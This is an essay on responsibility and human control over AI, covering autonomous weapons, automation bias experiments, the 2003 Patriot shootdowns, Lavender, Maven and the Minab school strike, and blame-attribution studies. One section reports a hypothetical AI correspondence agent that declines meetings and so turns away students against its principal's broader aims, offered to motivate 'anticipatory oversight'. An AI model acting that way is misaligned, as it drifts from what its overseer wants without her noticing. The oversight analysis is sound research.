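Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that the debate about responsibility gaps distracts from the danger itself, and propose discussing control gaps instead. An agent, whether a machine, an organisation or a person, has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it cannot respond to moral reasons. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol makes him worse at noticing and acting on reasons to brake, which exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun dazzled her has no control gap.

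They also argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame for a machine's act is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so the two halves of the definition contradict each other.

This argument works against the gap as they define it. But someone can consistently make the weaker claim that blame *seems* called for although nobody deserves it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain such cases by saying that either the death was an accident or people have overlooked someone involved earlier, such as an engineer or a regulator, who is indirectly to blame.

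Sparrow points out that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war-crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that comparing machines to adults adds to the confusion. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, and nobody thinks that blame is missing when a young child does harm. That is true of the child, but people do tend to ask whether the parents were supervising.

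Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject what they call "deflationism", the attempt to dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp later proposed dividing the concept into two more precise ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

The new term has a practical advantage, because inspectors can look for control gaps before anyone dies. The battery had a control gap from its first evening beside the air route. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that the people who build, maintain and regulate such a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, and are in principle to blame for neglecting that duty even if no accident follows. Those people could give the operator meaningful control, or fit a technical barrier, such as a lock that prevents launches towards the air route. Regulators could ban batteries near airports.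 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also mention making the machine a full moral agent, but they doubt that this is possible at present.

However, they hold that a machine has a control gap exactly when the risk it poses is morally unacceptable. A battery that destroyed one airliner in a thousand years might therefore have no control gap, even if nobody understood how it worked and so nobody could give the victims' families the explanation they would want.

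### Deciding before the machine acts

An operator can look at missile launches one at a time, but AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, may take too many small steps for anyone to review them all. Baum and colleagues proposed a way of controlling such agents in September 2026. In their example, an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence deals with dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every one, the agent would be of little use. But decisions that each look sensible may form a bad pattern. The agent declines one meeting because the time is taken and another because the topic seems minor, and by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students who wanted supervision.

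Baum and colleagues explain the failure with a distinction from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. The agent tracked her "proximal" reasons, which concern the action at hand, such as avoiding a clash in her diary, but not her broader, longer-term "distal" reasons, such as her commitment to her students.

As a remedy, they propose "anticipatory oversight", in which she sets out these broader reasons in advance. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, what it should consider when the rules leave a question open, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reviews what it did. If she finds that she never mentioned the students, she revises the instructions and repeats the process.

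For this to give her real control, the instructions must preserve her reasons, not just a list of rules. She must be able to read the agent's records, and her revisions must change what it does. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents cannot yet meet these requirements, people should postpone using them.

Learning from experience works better for correspondence than for missiles. A research leader who has neglected a student can apologise and arrange a meeting, but a commander who forgot about airliners may find out only after one has been shot down. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft instructions in simulations first, which would help. For a weapon, the most useful instruction is to stop and ask a human, for instance whenever an aircraft is on a civil route. But the human then needs enough time and information to give a sensible answer.

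### The moral crumple zone

An operator who lacks this kind of control may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such an operator to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the impact of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure she could barely control. Elish notes that this can happen by accident or by intention.

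One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, so the water could not get through. A pressure relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators, faced with many alarms, thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

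A *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found problems throughout the system but wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of the cooling water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. No indicator showed them that the valves were closed. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the trouble with the pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

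Like the veto button on the battery, the operators' pump controls worked, but what the operators saw did not depend on what was happening in the reactor. A local journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened. If so, the meltdown would not have happened without their action, but this does not show that they deserved most of the blame. Their action also reflects badly on the designers, who let operators override the safety system without giving them the information to do so wisely.

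An operator becomes a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, when people blame her for more than she could control. The concept doesn't excuse every operator. One who has a clear radar picture, plenty of time and a working veto is to blame if she lets the missile launch because she isn't paying attention.

### Must a human decide to kill?

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a human must make every decision to kill, even if the machine makes no mistakes and a general has agreed to take responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to these weapons, separately from the responsibility gap.

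The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the human rights to life and due process imply a duty not to let machines start using lethal force unless a person has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that even if robots saved lives on average, it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill. He later wrote that such machines treat people as objects and reduce them to digital data.

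The ICRC argued in 2018 that it matters how people are killed as well as whether they are, including how the decision to kill them is made. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and restrict the others, for example by limiting their targets to military objects.

These arguments appeal to human dignity, the idea that nobody may treat a person as a mere thing. They are most persuasive when applied to the people an army intends to kill. A soldier may hold his fire because he sees that the enemy in his sights is a terrified boy, even though the law would allow him to shoot. A weapon that fires when its sensors detect a certain pattern would shoot the boy if he fit that pattern.

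The main reply is that fewer errors would serve potential victims better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they need not protect themselves and don't act out of fear or anger. If a machine would shoot down fewer airliners than human crews do, insisting on human crews would mean that more passengers die. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that it is wrong to violate one person's dignity even to save others. But nobody decides to kill passengers in either case, since both the crews and the machine misidentify the airliner as an attacker. So it's hard to see how human crews would show these passengers more respect, and the lower number of deaths should count for more.

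Asaro and Heyns object even to a machine that always hits the right person, so reducing errors does not fully answer them. Critics can reply that much human killing is no more respectful than killing by machine. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates never considers the individuals there, and a murderer driven by hatred does not respect his victim's dignity just by being human. Asaro might say that someone at least judged the artillery attack legitimate. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also makes a judgement, but he makes it earlier and may know much less about whom the weapon will kill. The difference is therefore one of degree, small if he sends the weapon against a warship for ten minutes but large if he lets it search a city for a week.

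Keeping a human in the loop would not necessarily meet the demand for dignity. If an operator approves a strike on a person after 20 seconds, based on a number, that person has received hardly more consideration than if the software had decided alone. To decide as Asaro intends, the operator would need at least enough time and information to make it fair to blame her. An army that gave her both would have to accept firing more slowly.

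## Do operators exercise that control in practice?

An operator with enough information, enough time and a working veto may still do whatever the program recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, as when a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose because a program recommended it. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a doctor misses a dangerous combination of drugs that the program didn't flag. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

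### Experiments with robots and cadets

In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues published two experiments in which people acted as drone operators. The participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each labelled friend or enemy. They then saw one of the pictures again without its label and had to say whether it had been friend or enemy. A robot gave its own answer, and the participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them photographs of civilians, including children, and of damage from drone strikes so that they would take the task seriously.

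The robot's advice was random, and the participants knew it could be wrong. But when it contradicted their judgement, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to little better than chance.

The participants had only a fleeting memory and no way to check it. Someone unsure what she saw may sensibly listen to a second opinion, and nobody had told them that this one was worthless. So the experiments show how easily people defer when they are unsure, but they reveal less about an operator who has the evidence in front of her.

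*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people who did have evidence to check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of these features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

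For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, published rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
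| The same, when the AI's advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, published rate | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The published rates for following wrong advice seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates exclude those rounds, which is probably why they are about twice as high. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

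Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful, because they count everyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. They say they limited the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but it contains 516 rounds, almost as many as would be expected if they had included all AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI in four of the nine conditions, that total would be about 524. Many of the supposed rejections were therefore probably rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed.

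It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but say they can't prove it. The civilians did no better than chance during practice, so they had little reason to trust their own answers. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would resist bad advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI explain the gap. Chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys, which may also have contributed.

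The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, though paying attention to testing is sensible. An army could mislead careful officers in the same way by telling them that a classifier had passed its tests without adding that none of the tests took place near an airport.

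Together, the two studies suggest that the chance to check matters a great deal. If people did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, about one cadet in nine and one civilian in three gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Both rough estimates are well below the two-thirds in Holbrook's experiments, but the West Point study differed from those experiments in its task, adviser and participants.

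Neither study reproduced an operator's working conditions. The volunteers were not tired, no superior was waiting for an answer, and the advice was wrong about half the time. A real system is wrong far less often, which may make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because it included no cases where the adviser failed to raise a necessary alarm.

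Officers say their trust in AI has limits. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and left humans some control. But officers may be less cautious on duty than their survey answers suggest.

### One thousand recommendations

In a hypothetical case, a targeting program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are correct and 50 would kill the wrong people. One operator accepts them all and stops none of the errors. Another spots 60 per cent of the errors but also rejects 4 per cent of the correct recommendations. She stops 30 errors, lets 20 through and blocks 38 correct recommendations.

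A commander who counts only correct decisions will prefer the first operator, who is right 950 times without doing anything, to the second, who is right 942 times. The second is the better operator only if preventing 30 wrongful attacks matters more than losing 38 sound ones. Most people would say it does if the sound targets can still be attacked the next day. The answer is less clear if those targets are bombers on their way to a city.

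She overrules the program 68 times and is wrong in 38 of those cases, more than half. If a commander reviewed each refusal and reprimanded her for every mistake, she would soon learn to approve everything. An operator who has the right to refuse therefore has to be allowed to be wrong fairly often.

She is useful because she has information that the program lacks or has ignored. If she knew nothing and rejected 68 recommendations at random, she would stop only three or four errors and block about 65 sound attacks. More time would not help her without new information, just as ten minutes would not have helped the air-defence operator who had only the original screen.

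Time matters once there is something to look at. Twenty seconds may be enough to compare a building with a recent photograph already on the screen, but not to request a new one or telephone someone who knows the area. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 recommendations take about five and a half hours without a break. Few people could concentrate for that long, so a steady 60 per cent is probably an overestimate.

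### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.

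The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew who believe a missile is heading for their radar have a strong reason to fire immediately.

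Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate was likely to kill somebody, as with the battery beside the civil air route.

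Automation bias partly explains why the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, but they also had very little evidence that the software had misclassified it. Telling them to be more sceptical would have been pointless without a working link to someone who could see the rest of the airspace.

Greater scepticism towards machines can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a slightly weaker claim. AEGIS recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil identification code, but crew members under stress misread the information on their screens and reported that it was descending and sending a military code.

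### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants and that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said the army knew that about one in ten of those marked was misidentified. Some said that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an air strike, mainly to check that the person was a man.

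If that account is right, the approval was almost worthless, because checking that the target is a man does not distinguish a militant from a shopkeeper with similar phone records. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and most of them could have passed the check.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They write that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

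Outsiders can't settle this without records of how long officers took and what they looked at. But the account Kahn and colleagues favour moves responsibility up the chain of command more than it reduces it, because a commander who decides that 90 per cent confidence is enough to kill someone has accepted the expected errors in advance.

### AI targeting in Iran

The US military's main targeting software in the 2026 war with Iran was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, surveillance reports and other data, and helps staff find targets and plan attacks. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven before the war could match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

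This speed allowed a very large campaign. The military struck more than 3,000 targets in the first week and 13,000 by the ceasefire 38 days later, according to congressional testimony by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Mother Jones. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in May that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That may be true, but it doesn't show how much checking those people did.

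Air Force Times reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. The figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report and measure image recognition. They are weak evidence about Maven's performance two years later, or about an attack in which the main known error was in a database.

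### What is known about Minab

In that attack, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, which stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. There is strong evidence that the United States fired them. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said a military investigation had preliminarily reached the same conclusion.

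In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the US administration had neither directly accepted blame for the strike on a school in Iran nor formally released any findings. In mid-October the Pentagon said its inquiry was still going on, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

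A United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*). Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* quotes the mission's conclusion, based on the repeated hits, that the school was the "intended point of impact". Someone who aimed at the building may still have believed it was a military one. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

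AI's role in the strike is much less certain. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that journalists have not shown that an AI chose the school as a target by itself. Most of the more specific claims come from officials who spoke anonymously about the unreleased Pentagon inquiry.

Bloomberg published the fullest account, which cites more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. When planners prepared for the war, some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

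Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports, from the same investigation, that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. It also reports that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

Three of CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

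Both accounts could be true, since the platform might have warned that a record was old without detecting that the building had become a school. But they support different judgements of the people involved. Staff who trusted Maven to find contradictions made an error of omission, and whoever trained them shares responsibility for it. Anyone who saw a warning and dismissed it to save time chose to do so, with enough control to deserve blame.

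Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there was no sign that its software had failed. After the strike, it added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in intelligence, which suggests that such a check was technically possible, though not that Palantir had previously promised it. If staff expected the check and Palantir didn't think it was part of the product, then nobody had taken responsibility for it. The new feature may catch some errors, but it will also give staff a better reason to stop looking for errors themselves.

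The same thing could have happened without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases they used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. An analyst doubted the target but failed to stop the attack. To show that AI made a difference in Minab, investigators would have to establish that staff skipped a check because they relied on Maven, or because it supplied targets faster than they could examine them. Records of who approved the site, what warnings they saw and how long they took could largely settle that question.

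### What would help operators

Operators are not bound to fail. The cadets usually resisted bad advice when they could check it, and armies can arrange for more checking.

Training can help if it gives people practice at finding errors. In an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore lead people to rely on AI too much. The Patriot crews needed practice with false alarms in particular, including ones to which the software assigned high confidence.

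Operators have to keep practicing on the job, because people become bad at noticing things that rarely happen. Airports insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage so that screeners see weapons more often than passengers bring them. An army could likewise plant false targets among the AI's recommendations, as long as the software made it impossible to fire at them.

Slower procedures would often be less of a burden than their opponents suggest. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Somebody could have checked the school in Minab long before the war began, because its site had been in the database for years. The Patriot crew had no chance to check its target in advance.

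Commanders can also choose which decisions get the most attention. Suppose someone can pick out the 100 riskiest of the 1,000 recommendations, and 40 of the 50 errors are among them. If the operator reviews only those 100, she can spend more than three minutes on each without working any longer than before. If the extra time lets her spot 90 per cent of the errors among them, and she still rejects 4 per cent of the sound recommendations, she will stop 36 errors instead of 30 and block only two or three sound attacks instead of 38.

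Fourteen errors would still get through, and nobody would have looked at ten of them. The method also depends on knowing where errors are likely. Some signs are obvious, such as old photographs, a nearby school, or a disagreement between two databases. Warnings about these signs must be rare enough for people to take them seriously. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes research on "alert fatigue", in which people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. It adds that long explanations of an AI's output can overwhelm people and increase their reliance on the AI. When intelligence is old, a better safeguard might be to block approval of the target until someone other than the person who proposed it has looked at a recent photograph.

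Finally, operators need to be able to refuse without ruining their careers. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when satellites indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right, but he could not be sure at the time, and he later received a reprimand for failing to keep his log up to date. An army that wants its operators to use their judgement has to accept refusals that turn out to be mistaken, if the operator had a good reason.

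## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine decide together?

When a decision made with AI kills someone, relatives, colleagues, journalists and sometimes jurors decide whom to blame. As a result, a driver may go to prison, or a carmaker may come under pressure to improve its software. Operators who see a colleague punished for overruling a machine may stop overruling it.

Psychologists study these judgements mostly by asking volunteers to read an invented case and rate the people and machines in it. The ratings can't show who deserves blame. If nine out of ten volunteers blamed the operator who let the battery destroy the airliner, they might blame her only because nobody had told them why the 95 per cent figure was misleading. Even so, their response would give a court good reason to explain the figure before judging her.

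### How overseers judge themselves

Overseers get bored and distracted, so designers may want software to block their most dangerous choices. This can make accidents less likely, but it also takes control from someone whose job is partly to ensure that a human is responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how such restrictions affect overseers' judgements of their own responsibility.

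In one experiment, 274 online volunteers supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten 40-second videos, each showing the drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. They then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. Some volunteers could choose from six actions. For others, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. One of the available actions always saved the drone, except in the last round, when the drone crashed whatever the volunteers did. Afterwards, they rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

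Volunteers left with only one action felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. The answers of volunteers with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. Volunteers also made better decisions only when the AI left them a single action. Greying out two or four actions probably didn't help because the AI removed the worst ones first, and few people would have chosen those anyway. So the dilemma arose only under the strictest restriction, which made the drone safer but also made people feel less responsible.

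Nobody could save the drone in the last round, yet volunteers with several actions still felt more responsible than those with only one. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided, which volunteers with a single action had seldom experienced. Faas and colleagues could check this by comparing only volunteers who made no mistakes in the first nine rounds.

Volunteers in all four groups rated the developer about equally responsible, so those who felt less responsible themselves did not hold the developer more responsible. The evidence on the AI is less clear. Faas and colleagues conclude that the AI's responsibility rating did not change either, but they found a difference when they tested the group with one action against the group with six.

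A designer could misuse these results by showing the overseer a second action that never works, so that the overseer keeps feeling responsible. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their volunteers could always reject every action, for example, but did so in less than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them all could not save the drone.

People also have a motive to judge themselves kindly. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes an earlier study in which people who made decisions jointly with an AI tended to take responsibility for good outcomes and assign responsibility for bad ones to the AI. Judgements by outsiders are therefore a useful comparison.

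### Does a machine that seems to have a mind get more blame?

Joo's own experiments studied how outsiders assign responsibility. In the first, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they assigned 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI, such as an ability to plan or feel, gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

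To test whether seeing a mind in an AI causes people to blame it more, Joo varied how the stories described the AI. Some of the 163 people in the second experiment read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. Others read about a nameless program that did the same thing. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how much each party was at fault, Tay scored 3.0 and the nameless program 2.4. Giving the AI a personality did not reduce the ratings for the programmer and the company, which were slightly but not significantly higher.

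In the third experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Naming the AI Tony and saying it played the guitar raised its share of responsibility from 6 to 10 per cent, while the company's share fell from 29 to 23 per cent.

The second and third experiments seem to conflict over whether a humanlike AI protects its maker from blame, probably because their questions differed. When shares must add up to 100 per cent, giving the AI a larger share leaves less for everyone else. People who could rate each party separately blamed Tay more without blaming the company less. This fits the philosophers' point that blame is not a fixed amount.

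The evidence that the company benefits is also weak. Joo tested only for differences in the direction she had predicted, and the fall in the company's share was barely statistically significant. Neither that fall nor the rise in Tony's share would have been significant under the more usual test, which looks for differences in both directions. The finding that a humanlike AI gets more blame has better support, because it appeared in all three experiments. But even Tony got a smaller share than any of the humans and organisations in the story.

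### Blaming machines, giving them duties and punishing them

People's answers also depend on which kind of responsibility they are asked about. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about bail decisions. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In one survey, 200 people read about an AI or a human advising a judge, and in the other, 194 people read about an AI or a human deciding alone. Each person read eight cases based on real defendants' records, four with an AI and four with a human, and rated statements about different meanings of responsibility.

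Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, and rated the two similarly on causing the outcome and owing compensation. But they were more likely to say that a human had the task, the authority, the skill and the duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes than that an AI did. They gave their highest ratings to the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the decision, whether it was a human or an AI.

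It is odd to blame an AI as much as a human while thinking the AI had less of a duty. One explanation is that respondents rated blame among the lowest items for both, which left little room for a difference. In the survey about advisers, the judge always followed the advice, but nobody asked respondents how much the judge was to blame. The surveys therefore can't show how people divide blame between a machine and the person who relies on it. They do provide some evidence about younger adults, since about two-thirds of the respondents were under 35.

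A larger survey found that people held humans more responsible than machines and thought they deserved more punishment. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 US residents a story about an offence in medicine or war. An AI program, a robot or a human had committed it, either under human supervision or autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 3, humans scored 2.3 for responsibility and machines 1.5. For deserving punishment, humans scored 2.4 and machines 1.4.

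Differences between the stories probably explain much of the conflict with the bail surveys. A judge who releases someone who later commits a crime hasn't necessarily made a mistake, whereas the larger survey dealt with offences. When someone commits an offence, people want to know whether he knew what he was doing, and respondents thought the humans were far more aware of their actions than the machines (1.9 against 0.5).

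Respondents wanted to punish machines to some extent, although on average they thought punishment would neither deter the machines nor give them what they deserved. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will want to punish robots, but it doesn't show whether punishing a machine makes sense.

Respondents to the survey also held a supervised machine less responsible than an autonomous one, and its supervisor more responsible. They put more responsibility on the manufacturer and the other parties when the machine was autonomous. A company that adds a supervisor to its system may therefore be blamed less, even if the supervisor can't do much.

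### When a driver shares control with a car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies a more equal partnership. In each of its stories, a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can intervene, and either may be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the driver who swerved, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, so both make a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, though the size of the difference varied widely between studies.

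| Study | What participants read | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Short stories in which the car must hit one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Imitation newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Imitation newspaper articles | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Only the last study used a nationally representative sample, and it found the smallest difference. The machine scored about 66 points and the human 68 to 69. Awad and colleagues count this as a replication, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They also predict that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, but a difference of less than three points is weak support for that prediction.

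Their better evidence is that the machine got less blame for the same mistake when it shared control with a human. In the first study, a machine that drove the car scored 68 for blame if another machine was monitoring it and 57 if a human was. In the second, a fully automated car scored 76, while a machine that drove under human supervision scored 60. This pattern resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. The national survey did not include cars without a human driver, so it can't show whether this larger effect holds for the general public.

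A later paper, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found more blame for machines, but in a different situation. In the study, 195 students read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. They gave an AI program 44 points of blame out of 100 and a railway worker 32, regardless of whether the trolley was diverted. Another 194 students read a version in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge. They judged pushing more harshly than doing nothing, but their judgments of the human and the AI did not differ significantly.

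These results don't refute the car studies, because Zhang and colleagues' AI acted alone, so no human in the story could share the blame, and the AI had to choose between deaths instead of making an obvious mistake. Awad and colleagues' participants also put a lot of blame on machines that acted alone. Results vary even among trolley experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, one earlier team found that people blamed humans considerably more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost equally for either. Another team found that people judged humans and robots by the same standard.

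### The radiologist who disagreed with the AI

An operator who overrules a machine risks being the only one who was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published it in the journal *NEJM AI*. The experiment used two cases, one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

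In the brain case, just over 56 per cent of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The researchers also told some participants how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

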